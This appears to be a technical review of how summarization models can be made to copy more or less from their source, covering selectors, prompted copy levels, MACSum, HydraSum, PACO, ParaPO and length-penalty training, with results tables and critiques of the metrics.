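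Adams and colleagues suggest that the model learns little from bad summaries it was unlikely to write. Summarizers tend to copy, so they are already unlikely to write a bad summary in new wording. The best strategy on average used good summaries to which the model gave a low probability and bad ones to which it gave a high probability. Chemists who read summaries of 25 papers marked 1.90 errors per summary from the model trained this way, compared with 3.24 before calibration. However, they ranked its summaries as the least relevant.

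In the chemical collection, the human references have an average density of 3.5 and the paraphrases 3.1, while the summarizer's own outputs average 9.7. Even the "extractive" examples therefore usually copied much less than the model already did. The result shows that a contrast in copying is a poor substitute for a contrast in accuracy, but not what would happen if the good examples copied as much as the model's own summaries.

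A second set of experiments in the same paper used the models' own summaries as training examples, ranked by similarity to the human reference. The average density of the chemical summaries rose from 9.2 to 11.4, although the ranking did not directly reward copying. A developer who trains a model on its own best outputs should therefore measure extractiveness before and after training.

### Selectors from 2025 and 2026

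Recent systems have better language models to write the candidates and to check them, but those described below leave extractiveness out of the choice.

In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to summarize what the political left or right says about a topic. Llama wrote nine summaries for each input, and a second language model scored them for faithfulness and for how many of the main points they included. The researchers kept the highest-scoring summary. They also trained Llama to prefer its own higher-scoring summaries.

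| Method | Faithfulness, human judges | Density | New four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary, no selection | 0.642 | 1.8 | 93.0% |
| Best of nine | 0.673 | 1.4 | 94.9% |
| Training on the ranked summaries | 0.724 | 1.4 | 95.3% |

Faithfulness here is the share of a summary's main points that the source articles support. It rose while copying fell slightly, so extra copying cannot explain the gain. This is the kind of evidence needed to show effective faithfulness, even though Ri and colleagues measured copying only afterwards. But their summaries contained little copied text to begin with, so the result may not hold for a summarizer that copies heavily.

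*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a method that selects sentences instead of whole summaries. A program pools the sentences from several generated summaries and picks a fixed number, rewarding relevance and factual support and penalising repetition. With Llama 3 8B on CNN/Daily Mail, the share of content rated as supported by MiniCheck, an automatic checker, rose from 76.0% to 87.6%. In 100 pairwise comparisons, human judges preferred the summary made from selected sentences 61 times and the ordinary summary 26 times.

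The main results do not report extractiveness, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing copied sentences. Pham and colleagues found that automatic checkers favour such sentences, and *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports that extractive summaries still receive the highest average MiniCheck scores. The human judges also rated the selected summaries more consistent with the source, by 4.47 to 4.03 out of 5, but more copying could produce that improvement too. Wang and colleagues could settle the question by comparing their summaries with a control that copies equally often.

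Some selectors are only prompts. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) includes one that has a language model choose among three summaries, weighting faithfulness and coverage of the main ideas at 35% each, and coherence and concision at 15% each. Two equally accurate summaries could get the same score even if one quotes the document and the other paraphrases it.

### When the reader wants exact wording

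Letting the system choose the level of copying makes the most sense when the user cares only about accuracy. The user cannot know in advance which documents the model will paraphrase badly, but a selector can compare candidate summaries with the source and choose a more extractive one when the paraphrase is inaccurate.

But under Ladhak and colleagues' rule, the only reason to copy is to stay accurate. Suppose a lease says "The tenant shall give sixty days' written notice", and one candidate copies this while another says that tenants must write to the landlord sixty days before they leave. If the classifier accepts both, the selector picks the paraphrase. That suits a tenant who wants the gist, but one preparing for a dispute needs the clause itself, and the system cannot determine from the lease which kind of tenant wants the summary.

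A better detector would make this problem worse. When a weak detector rejects an accurate paraphrase, the selector falls back on the copied version. A perfect detector would accept every accurate paraphrase, so the selector would copy only when no candidate with less copying was accurate. The oracle's 98% does not account for the reader's need for exact words.

Reversing the preference, so that the selector takes the most extractive faithful candidate, would only move the problem to readers who want a plain explanation. A developer can instead let the reader set the range and the system choose within it:

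Choose the candidate with the highest faithfulness score among those whose extractiveness lies in the requested range

The system could use Ladhak and colleagues' rule by default for readers with no preference. For readers with a preference, it would still need to handle documents for which no candidate in the range passes the check. It could write more candidates or tell the reader that it found no reliable summary at that level. If it silently widened the range, a reader who had asked for the exact clause might receive a paraphrase and mistake it for the original wording.

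## Asking a language model for a stated level of copying

A reader could also state the level of copying in the request, for example by asking for a summary in which 90% of the words come from the article. A general language model needs no control tokens or separate model for each level, but its summary may not match the level requested. Most tests of this use a collection of summaries that people were commissioned to write.

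### Summaries written to order

Chan and colleagues took their levels of copying from existing human summaries, whose writers had not aimed at any particular level. In *MACSUM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) instead gave four native English speakers explicit instructions for summarizing CNN/Daily Mail articles and meeting transcripts. The instructions specified length (short, normal or long), extractiveness (normal, high or full) and specificity (the density of names, numbers and other details). They could also name a topic and, for meetings, a speaker.

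A program chose the length, extractiveness and specificity at random, and annotators chose the topics and speakers. The annotators then wrote a summary that met all these requirements, though in rare cases they could skip a combination that was too difficult. The dataset contains 8,333 summaries of 1,353 texts, or about six per text. Developers can therefore compare human summaries of the same article at different levels of copying, which they cannot do with CNN/Daily Mail or Newsroom.

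Zhang and colleagues measure extractiveness as the average of the copy rates for two-word and three-word sequences. In the news part of the training data, this average is 29% for normal summaries, 39% for high and 63% for full.

Full copying made some of the meeting summaries hard to read, because people do not speak in complete sentences. One annotator's summary of a product meeting keeps the speaker's stumbles, including "decide which which angle we're gonna go to or both". A model given the same instruction produced a string of grammatically unconnected fragments.

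### Text prompts and learned prefixes

Zhang and colleagues trained BART to follow the instructions in two ways. The first was to write the instruction in plain words before the source text, as in "Length: Long; Extractiveness: High". This works like a set of control tokens, except that BART already learned the words in pretraining.

The second method uses learned prefixes. Each value of length, extractiveness and specificity has its own group of vectors, which training adjusts. The program adds up the vectors for the requested values and places the result in front of the text's own vectors in every layer of the network. This prefix acts like a few extra words of input, although its vectors don't correspond to actual words.

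To score the results, Zhang and colleagues compare each summary with the human one written to the same order:

Control error = |extractiveness of the model's summary − extractiveness of the human summary| / extractiveness of the human summary

They also report how much extractiveness rises for each step up in the requested level.

| System | News: control error | News: rise per level | Meetings: control error | Meetings: rise per level |
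|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 0 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.088 |
| BART without the order | 1.177 | 0 | 0.544 | 0 |
| Text prompt | 0.802 | 0.239 | 0.504 | 0.067 |
| Learned prefix | 1.111 | 0.055 | 0.493 | 0.020 |
| Both | 1.136 | 0.133 | 0.511 | 0.015 |

On news, the text prompt clearly did best, but the amount of copying in its summaries still differed from the human level by an average of 80% of that level. The model had learned to copy more when asked for a higher level, but it increased its copying too much, by 0.239 for each step up, compared with 0.141 for the human writers. On meetings, none of the three methods reduced the error by more than a tenth.

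The control error is at most 1 for a summary that shares no two-word sequence with its source, but it has no upper limit for one that copies too much. A system that never copied a two-word sequence would therefore have scored better on news than every system in the table except the text prompt. Errors above 1 mostly come from BART copying heavily when the human writer did not.

Two evaluators also judged whether each summary followed its instruction, using 30 summaries per system from each collection. For extractiveness on news, 73% of the text-prompt summaries did, compared with 77% of the human-written ones, a difference of about one summary in 30. Nearly a quarter of the human-written summaries failed, perhaps because nobody had defined "high" with a number.

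### A decoder for each end of the scale

HydraSum, which mixes two decoders with a weight g, offers another way to set the level. Instead of letting the decoders drift apart by themselves, Goyal and colleagues also trained a version in which they decided what each one learned. They sorted the human summaries by two-word copy rate, cut the list into five equal groups, and gave each group a fixed weight g* of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The loss was

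Loss = −Σ log[(1 − g*) × P(first decoder) + g* × P(second decoder)]

where the sum runs over the words of the human summary. The least extractive fifth of the summaries trains only the first decoder, the most extractive fifth trains only the second, and the middle groups train both.

They compared this with BART models trained on two text prompts, "Low" and "High". The table shows the two-word copy rate at the low and high ends of each method's range, along with the rates for ordinary BART and the human summaries.

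| | CNN | Newsroom | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts "Low" and "High" | 68% to 83% | 62% to 84% | 21% to 24% |
| Two separated decoders | 48% to 82% | 44% to 85% | 16% to 29% |
| Ordinary BART | 80% | 80% | 27% |
| Human summaries | 43% | 46% | 16% |

Nearly all the extra range on CNN and Newsroom was at the low end, where the first decoder came close to the human average. Intermediate values of g gave intermediate levels. Even on XSum, where the ordinary two-decoder version gave no control over copying, the separated decoders were 13 points apart.

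The comparison favours the decoders somewhat. The "Low" prompt covered half of the training summaries, while the first decoder learned mainly from the lowest groups. A model with five prompts, one for each fifth of the summaries, would have made the comparison fairer.

Crowd workers judged summaries of 50 CNN articles and rated 93% of the low-copying decoder's summaries factual, compared with 89% for the high-copying decoder and 83% for ordinary BART. The sample is too small to conclude much from these differences, but the results don't show the steep fall in faithfulness that Chan and colleagues found for low-copying requests. This may be because the low-copying decoder still takes almost half of its two-word sequences from the article.

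### Requests for 85, 90 or 100 percent

BART needed training on the control labels before it could follow them. In *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) tested whether general models could follow a numerical request without such training. They used the MACSum texts and replaced the labels "normal", "high" and "full" with 85%, 90% and 100%. They then prompted the model to summarize the article using, for example, 85% of words directly from the original document.

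A program then computed the copy rate for single words, which is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the source. If this rate was within 5 points of the target, the request counted as a success. Otherwise the program returned the summary to the model and repeated the request, up to 20 times. The failure rate is the share of requests that never succeeded.

| Model (news articles) | 85% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested | Published average | Average with levels weighted equally |
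|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 55.8% | 78.4% | 39.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.2% | 60.5% | 94.6% | 49.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama3-70B | 54.8% | 37.2% | 2.7% | 49.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-3-medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, changes the ranking. The published failure rates imply that 467 of the 547 news requests were for 85%, 43 were for 90% and 37 were for 100%. The published average therefore mostly reflects the 85% level, where GPT-4o did best. If each level counts equally, Llama3-70B is well ahead. On meetings, Llama3-70B also had the better published average, with a failure rate of 29.6% compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o.

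Ryu and colleagues attribute the failures to language models' difficulty with numbers, and note by contrast that the larger models almost never fail when asked for a topic. This explanation fits the 85% level, where a model would have to keep count of its new words, but not GPT-4o's results at 100%. A model can meet the 100% level without counting, by copying a few sentences from the article. GPT-4o still failed on 78% of the articles, probably because it has a strong tendency to paraphrase. Llama3-70B seems to have the opposite tendency, since it did well at 100% and poorly at 85%.

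Allowing 20 attempts at each request helped less than might be expected, because the attempts were far from independent. If they had been independent, a 5% chance of success on each would have been enough to satisfy 64% of requests, slightly more than GPT-4o managed. At the 90% level, GPT-4o either succeeded on the first attempt or never did. In one printed example, a model asked for 85% copying produced a summary made entirely of the article's words, then did the same when the request was repeated.

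The two smaller models probably failed 100% of the time for a different reason, such as extra text in their answers, though the paper reports no such problem. Human summaries written without instructions about copying average about 85% on this measure, so even a model that ignored the request should have landed between 80% and 90% on some articles. In a later study by some of the same researchers on the same collection, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B came within about 8 points of its target on average.

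Ryu and colleagues ran these models between April and October 2024, so the failure rates describe an earlier generation of models, although the paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2026. Nobody seems to have published the same test on models from 2026. A newer model that can run code might measure its own draft and correct it, so it wouldn't need to count while writing.

### Asking the model to explain its mistake

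Ryu and colleagues' remedy, guide-to-explain, adds a worked measurement and an instruction to the repeated request. For length, the program gives the model the word counts of the summary and the article and the resulting percentage. For copying, the printed prompt gives the measured share of source words. The program then instructs the model to explain why its calculation was wrong before writing a new summary. Ryu and colleagues also tested the measurement without the explanation on two models.

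| Failure rate for extractiveness | Request repeated | Measurement added | Measurement and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, news | 49.9% | 24.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, news | 39.3% | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5, news | 49.7% | not reported | 23.6% |
| Llama3-8B, news | 100% | not reported | 11.7% |
| Phi-3-medium, news | 100% | not reported | 100% |
| Llama3-70B, meetings | 29.6% | 13.3% | 0.6% |
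| GPT-4o, meetings | 76.5% | 80.2% | 17.3% |

The measurement halved Llama3-70B's failures but barely reduced GPT-4o's. With the explanation, both models succeeded on nearly every news article, after about three rounds on average. According to the paper's text, the method produced large reductions for both small models, but Phi-3-medium did not improve at all on extractiveness.

To account for why an explanation helps so much, Ryu and colleagues compare it to a person reviewing a mistake, but their own example makes this doubtful. The request was for 85% of the summary's words to come from the article, and the program's feedback was that 100% did. In its explanation, the model wrote that the true figure was 79.4% and that it would add more of the article's words. It then wrote a summary with fewer of them, at 86.8%, which counted as a success.

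In that case the explanation was false and pointed in the wrong direction, so it cannot have guided the correction. Perhaps it stopped the model from repeating its last answer. A control in which the model wrote something irrelevant before trying again would help separate the two possibilities, but Ryu and colleagues did not run one.

Automatic scorers rated the quality of the summaries. For the extractiveness requests, the overall score from one of them, UniEval, rose from 0.794 with plain repetition to 0.908 with the full method. No people judged whether the revised summaries were faithful.

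### Why a summary at 87% satisfies two requests

These failure rates also depend on a weak measure of copying. With a tolerance of 5 points, a summary with 87% copying satisfies both a request for 85% and a request for 90%.

A system that ignored the request and always wrote summaries at exactly 87% copying would satisfy every request for 85% or 90% and fail every request for 100%. Its failure rate would be 6.8% on the news articles, far below that of any model without the remedy, and 15.1% on meetings, below GPT-4o's rate with the remedy. Hitting 87% every time would take some skill, but a reader who moved the setting from normal to high would see no change.

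The human summaries show why the two targets are so close. In this table, the single-word figures are Ryu and colleagues' averages over the MACSum training summaries, and the phrase figures are Zhang and colleagues' averages for two-word and three-word sequences.

| Level ordered | News: single words | News: phrases | Meetings: single words | Meetings: phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.2% | 29% | 86.4% | 26% |
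| High | 90.0% | 39% | 88.9% | 32% |
| Full | 99.7% | 63% | 98.4% | 49% |

On the single-word measure, normal and high summaries differ on average by less than 5 points on news and by 2.5 on meetings. Individual normal summaries of news also vary widely, from 36% to 100%. The phrase measure separates the levels better. On news, ranges extending 5 points either side of the three phrase averages would meet only at 34%.

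Most of the single-word rate has little to do with copying, since common words and names count towards it. A long source also contains more of the words that a writer might choose independently. The meeting texts are more than three times as long as the news articles, and their normal summaries have a slightly higher single-word rate even though their writers copied fewer phrases.

HydraSum shows the same weakness in a model's output. On CNN articles, the two decoders of its ordinary version have coverages of 93% and 97%. Both would satisfy a request for 95% under Ryu and colleagues' tolerance. But one has a density of 5.7 and the other 11.7, so the average word in the latter's summaries belongs to a copied run about twice as long. Readers would notice this difference much sooner than the 4-point gap in coverage.

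A summary can also meet the single-word target while contradicting the plain meaning of the request. Dreyer and colleagues' near-copy about the supreme court scores 87% and would pass as a normal summary. Conversely, a summary can reach 100% without quoting anything if its writer builds new sentences from the article's vocabulary.

The fully extractive MACSum summaries lie between these extremes. If every word of a summary comes from copied runs with an average length of L words, then about one two-word sequence in L crosses a join between runs, and about two three-word sequences in L do. The phrase measure is then roughly

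1 − 1.5/L

This gives an L of about 4 for the news figure of 63% and about 3 for the meetings figure of 49%. These summaries take almost all their words from the source, but only three or four at a time. Someone who asks for "100% of the words from the contract" probably expects whole clauses.

A developer could keep Ryu and colleagues' loop but replace the measure. The program would report the share of the summary's three-word sequences that appear in the source, or the length of the longest copied run, and the prompt would state the target in the same terms. Wording the choice for readers is harder, because few people know what share of three-word sequences they want. A menu with an example summary at each level would let them choose without a number.

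### Several requests at once

Readers who care about copying usually care about length too, and changing a summary's length can change how much of it is copied. Suppose 51 words of a 60-word summary come from the source, a single-word copy rate of 85%. A model could shorten it to 50 words by deleting ten source words, which lowers the rate to 82% (41 of 50), or by deleting the nine new words and one source word, which raises it to 100%. Correcting the length can therefore undo an earlier correction to the copy rate.

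Ryu and colleagues found that even their remedy could not control all the attributes together. Correcting them one at a time, starting with the one furthest from its target, helped only modestly. Some of the same researchers extended this approach in PACO, the system presented in *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search*. PACO treats the order of corrections as a planning problem and solves it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The method tries out sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones.

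In PACO, a position is a complete summary and a move is a prompt that asks the model to correct one attribute. The search works as follows:

1. The model writes a first summary from a prompt that states all the targets.
2. From there, the program repeatedly chooses a correction, favouring those that have scored well and those it has rarely tried.
3. The model rewrites the summary, and the program measures all the attributes again.
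4. After eight rounds of search, with at most five corrections in a row, the program returns the best summary it has seen anywhere in the tree.

The score for each summary is

Score = 1/(D + ε) + S/10

D is the average distance from the targets for extractiveness, length and specificity, S is the average similarity to the requested topic and speaker, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because D averages percentage points with numbers of words, an error of 15 words in length counts three times as much as an error of 5 percentage points in copying, regardless of which matters more to the reader.

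The targets were the values measured in MACSum's human summaries. The next table gives Llama-3.3-70B's average distance from those targets, in percentage points for copying and in words for length. The two middle rows are controls that generated as many summaries as PACO and also kept the best one.

| Method | News: copying | News: length | Meetings: copying | Meetings: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
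| One prompt | 8.03 | 10.91 | 6.43 | 15.72 |
| All attributes together, repeated | 4.58 | 7.15 | 5.19 | 11.19 |
| One attribute at a time, random order | 5.17 | 6.62 | 5.44 | 11.16 |
| PACO | 4.49 | 4.81 | 4.91 | 7.63 |

Almost all the improvement in controlling copying came from generating several summaries and keeping the best. On news, this reduced the error from 8.03 to 4.58 points, and PACO's tree search reduced it by only another 0.09. Planning did noticeably improve control of length, which PACO also corrected most often. Its later corrections were mostly to length, presumably because earlier corrections had changed it.

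The search took 196 seconds per summary, compared with 23 for a single prompt. A developer who needs control over copying but not over length could get nearly the same accuracy by sampling several summaries and measuring each one.

PACO keeps the single-word measure, although its prompt asks the model to retain a percentage of the words "verbatim". An average error of 4.5 points is about as large as the difference between MACSum's normal and high levels on news. With a single prompt on news, the 70-billion-parameter model missed its copying targets by 8.03 points and Llama-3.2-1B missed them by 7.84. The larger model should have done better if both were following the number. They may instead have written ordinary summaries, which tend to be near the target anyway. A baseline that always aimed for the average human level would show whether this happened, but the paper does not include one.

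### Training a model to follow the request

Some recent work on controllable summaries does not measure copying. *Controllable Abstraction in Summary Generation for Large Language Models via Prompt Engineering* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports only how similar its summaries are to human ones, which cannot show whether the prompts controlled abstraction. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) describes training that lets a user favour completeness, conciseness or a balance of the two, but does not let them set a level of copying.

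The closest work on copying trains a model only to copy more. Long and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred answers came from prompts that told a model to copy from the supplied passage, and the rejected answers came from other ways of prompting. The pairs contained no request for a level of copying, so the model could not learn to follow such a request.

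A developer could adapt the method by putting a request into each pair. The same two summaries would appear twice. With a request for high copying, the more extractive summary would be the preferred one, and with a request for low copying, the other would be. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for copying, but the loss function suggests that it would force the model to read the request. For a single pair, the loss is

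Loss = log(1 + e^(−d))

where d measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred summary and away from the rejected one. If the model ignores the request, a shift of d in one version of the pair is a shift of −d in the other. The two losses add up to

log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d)

which is smallest at d = 0. A model that always copied more, or always copied less, would only raise its loss. It can lower the total only by responding to the request. In Chan and colleagues' supervised training, by contrast, DistilGPT2 could predict human summaries well while almost ignoring the token for copying.

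To produce useful summaries, such training would need pairs in which both summaries are faithful. Otherwise, a request for low copying would teach the model to prefer errors. The developer would also need a measure of copying that ranks the summaries in each pair as a reader would. A measure based on single words would rank Song and colleagues' false headline about German experts as the more extractive of the two.

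## Suppression compared with conditioning: quotations and response length

Nobody seems to have compared a uniform copy penalty with a requested level of copying on the same summarizer. Chan and colleagues compared hand-tuned with learned weights, but both versions had a target level. Dreyer and colleagues and Pham and colleagues tested penalties without a target. Developers still use penalties. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) describes a text-simplification reward that includes a penalty for copying the source sentence.

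The closest evidence comes from work on two related problems, memorised text and answer length. In both, researchers trained models on preference pairs in which the preferred response depends on the request.

### A switch for memorised text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Developers want to prevent this, partly for copyright reasons, but the same memory lets a model recite a famous poem on request. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer a paraphrase to the memorised original. Their work concerns copying from memory, not from a document supplied with the request.

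They built the preference pairs in four steps:

1. They sampled a million documents from a collection of web pages, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each, and compared its next 32 tokens with the real continuation.
2. They kept the 16,000 passages that the model reproduced most closely.
3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrote each passage in different words at about the same length.
4. They trained the first model by direct preference optimisation, with the paraphrase as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one.

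The loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), as in Long and colleagues' training. For an original passage x and its paraphrase y,

d = β × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(x)/π₀(x))]

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability before training, and β a constant set to 0.1.

Training reduced the share of book passages that Llama 3.1 8B continued almost verbatim from 15.6% to 1.6%, and the share of web passages from 33.4% to 21.6%. But the model's success rate at quoting the opening of a public-domain book or poem also fell, from 26.5% to 1.5%. A quotation counted as a success if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.5, so it could still contain many wrong words.

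The training passages were ordinary web text, such as a recruitment page for a medical centre in Nashville, yet the effect extended to classic poems. Chen and colleagues found a likely reason when they measured probabilities on 10,000 documents outside the training set. The passages that were most probable before training, and therefore probably memorised, tended to lose the most probability. The model had learned to avoid memorised text in general, including poems.

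For the conditional version, Chen and colleagues put a randomly chosen system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) in front of each pair. The preferred text was the paraphrase with "Copying: No" and the original with "Copying: Yes".

The table shows results for Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to follow instructions. Long overlaps are the share of 11-word sequences in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges answers to general requests. The last three rows are for models also trained on general preference data.

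| Training | Web passages reproduced | Long overlaps in creative writing | Quotations recalled | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% | 32.8 |
| Unconditional | 15.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 32.6 |
| Switch, "Yes" | 14.4% | 8.6% | 21.0% | 26.4 |
| Switch, "No" | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 5.2 |
| Unconditional, with general data | 16.7% | 7.1% | 16.5% | 34.1 |
| Switch, "Yes", with general data | 16.1% | 8.6% | 27.5% | 34.8 |
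| Switch, "No", with general data | 7.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% | 23.9 |

Unconditional training cut quotation recall from 28.0% to 5.5%, while the best model with a switch kept it at 27.5% under "Yes". Part of that difference comes from general preference data, which made up half of that model's training pairs. Without general data, recall was 5.5% after unconditional training and 21.0% with the switch. With general data, the figures were 16.5% and 27.5%, although it made up only a tenth of the unconditional model's pairs. The switch therefore seems to account for between 11 and 16 points of recall.

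Under "Yes", the overlap in creative writing also returns to 8.6%, almost exactly its original level. The switch turns off the suppression of both quotations and unwanted copying.

Even with general data, the "No" setting lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.8 to 23.9. The unconditional model without general data copied less in creative writing (5.5% against 6.3%) and kept its score at 32.6. On these figures, a developer of a story-writing application that never needs quotations would do better with unconditional training, though "No" suppressed web passages much more strongly.

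When Chen and colleagues told the original Tulu model, without any further training, that its output must be completely original, the overlap in creative writing fell only from 8.7% to 8.4%, but quotation recall fell from 28.0% to 17.3%. Unlike a request for a story, a request for a famous poem makes it obvious that the answer will be a quotation.

Chen and colleagues set the switch themselves for each test. They did not test whether a system could choose the setting from the user's request, even though "Provide the first 100 words of" a named book makes it fairly clear what the user wants. The pairs contained passages without user requests, so the model could not learn from them which setting a request calls for.

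The same mechanism probably applies to summaries, in that training against copying in general also removes copying that users ask for, and a stated request can preserve it. The effect may differ in size, because a summarizer has the source text in its input and does not need to have memorised it. A program can also check a quotation against the source, or copy it directly. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) describes a decoding method that inserts verified spans from the input, and suggests using it for legal evidence and configuration values, where a small error matters.

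The switch also works only because the model still has the text memorised. *Apertus* (2025), a family of open language models, was instead pre-trained with selected tokens left out of the loss. In its developers' tests, the models did not reproduce passages even after 128 exposures. A system prompt cannot make a model recall a quotation it never memorised, though the model could still copy from a supplied document.

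### A length penalty against a stated length

The comparison is more direct for length, because researchers have tested both a uniform penalty and a stated limit on the same model. Human and automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers, so training on their preferences makes answers longer, much as a reward for faithfulness encourages copying.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, correct for this by penalising length in every answer with a fixed weight α. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, object that such methods assume one best length for each question. A good answer to a request for information about a tennis player could be a few sentences or several pages long, depending on where it will appear.

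They therefore put the limit into the request. They started with 3,200 pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred to the other, and dropped the 223 pairs whose lengths differed by less than ten words. Each remaining pair produced two new ones:

- One has a limit that both answers satisfy, so the original preference stands.
- The other has a limit between the two lengths, so only the shorter answer satisfies it and becomes the preferred one.

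This rule reverses the preference in 1,894 of the 5,954 new pairs, those where the better answer was longer. The paper gives the figure as 1,083, but that is the number of pairs where the better answer was shorter. The model also trained on the original pairs, so it learned to answer without a length limit too.

For the test, Yuan and colleagues took 802 general requests and limited the length of each answer to that of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit lost automatically. Otherwise, GPT-4 compared it with that shortest answer. The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B. The last column gives the average length of its answers to the same kind of request without a limit.

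| Training | Over the limit | Wins | Words, limit stated | Words, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | 65.8% | 4.6% | 216 | 211 |
| Uniform penalty, α = 0.01 | 63.8% | 5.2% | 217 | 204 |
| Uniform penalty, α = 0.1 | 45.0% | 7.7% | 178 | 187 |
| Stated limits | 7.1% | 13.6% | 151 | 220 |

The stronger penalty shortened answers whether or not the user had asked for brevity, but the model trained on stated limits averaged 151 words with a limit and 220 without one. When Yuan and colleagues cut the limits to a tenth of their original size, almost every answer from the ordinary model was too long, and the penalised model showed a similar trend. Fewer than 10% of answers from the model trained on stated limits were too long.

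The higher win rate comes almost entirely from more answers staying within the limit. Dividing each method's win rate by its share of answers within the limit gives 13.5% for ordinary training, 14.0% for the stronger penalty and 14.6% for stated limits. Answers that met the limit were about equally good under all three methods, so learning to follow the limit did not visibly lower their quality.

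The penalised model's preference training included no length instructions, so its failure to follow them is unsurprising. A larger α would have brought more answers under the limits, but it would also have shortened answers for users who wanted detail. Training on limits can also shorten answers when no limit is given. With Llama 3 8B, the average length of these answers fell from 188 words to 158. The method had less room to improve Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already followed instructions well. That model exceeded the limit only 7.1% of the time after ordinary preference training and 3.1% after training on limits.

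A fixed correction for length can also fail when it is applied to evaluation scores. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model to remove the advantage of long answers. Yuan and colleagues moved one model's score from 23% to 29% by changing only the lengths they requested.

### L1 and the length of reasoning

Yuan and colleagues set a maximum. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to hit an exact length, which is closer to a requested level of copying. Their model is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. They added "Think for n tokens" to each of 40,000 maths problems, drew n at random between 100 and 4,000, and used reinforcement learning with the reward

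Reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − tokens written|

A response that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 in reward, and an error of about 3,300 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer. The penalty has the same structure as the target term in the toy model, except that it grows with the error instead of the squared error.

A second version, L1-Max, treats n as a ceiling:

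Reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α(n − tokens written) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer at the length limit scores 0.5, a shorter one scores more, and a longer one scores gradually less. Wrong answers score 0 at any length.

Aggarwal and Welleck compared both 1.5-billion-parameter versions with models that do not write long chains of reasoning, matching the lengths as closely as they could. Each cell gives average accuracy on four collections of maths problems, followed by the average number of tokens.

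| Comparison model | Its own result | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 41.0% (752) | 41.2% (758) | 46.2% (720) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% (824) | 41.9% (820) | 48.5% (866) |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% (840) | 42.2% (859) | 47.8% (816) |

The ceiling worked better than the exact target in every row. L1-Exact was about one point less accurate than a model with the same starting point and no length control, while L1-Max was as accurate as that model. An exact target forces the model to use as many tokens on an easy problem as on a hard one.

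L1-Exact matches the requested length more closely on average than in single answers. On maths, the average length was within about 3% of the request, but answers that were too long offset answers that were too short. The root-mean-square error, which does not let them cancel, was 18.4%. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10.0% but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths. On general-knowledge questions, which were not in the training data, the average error was 40.5%. A summarizer trained on news to meet a copying target could similarly miss the target on contracts.

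The method has been used commercially. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both of L1's rewards, with five token budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 instead of the continuous range.

Aggarwal and Welleck did not test a uniform length penalty, so their L1 results show that a model can learn to follow a length target, but not that a target works better than a penalty. Their main baseline, S1, controls length by cutting the reasoning off or adding the word "Wait" to prolong it.

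*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives a short proof against a uniform penalty on reasoning length. Suppose accuracy rises with length L until it levels off at L*, and the reward is accuracy minus λL. The response with the highest reward stops where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy, which happens before L* for any positive λ. This is the same needless penalty as in the toy model. But *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of a single sampled answer eventually falls as reasoning gets longer, so some shortening can help. The best penalty strength varied between methods and models, just as the effect of a given copying penalty did in the Amazon experiment.

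Length penalties seem to reduce accuracy most on hard problems. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty on every step of reasoning severely lowered accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths contest. Long reasoning on such problems can be necessary, like a quotation in a summary, but the penalty discourages it as much as it discourages waste.

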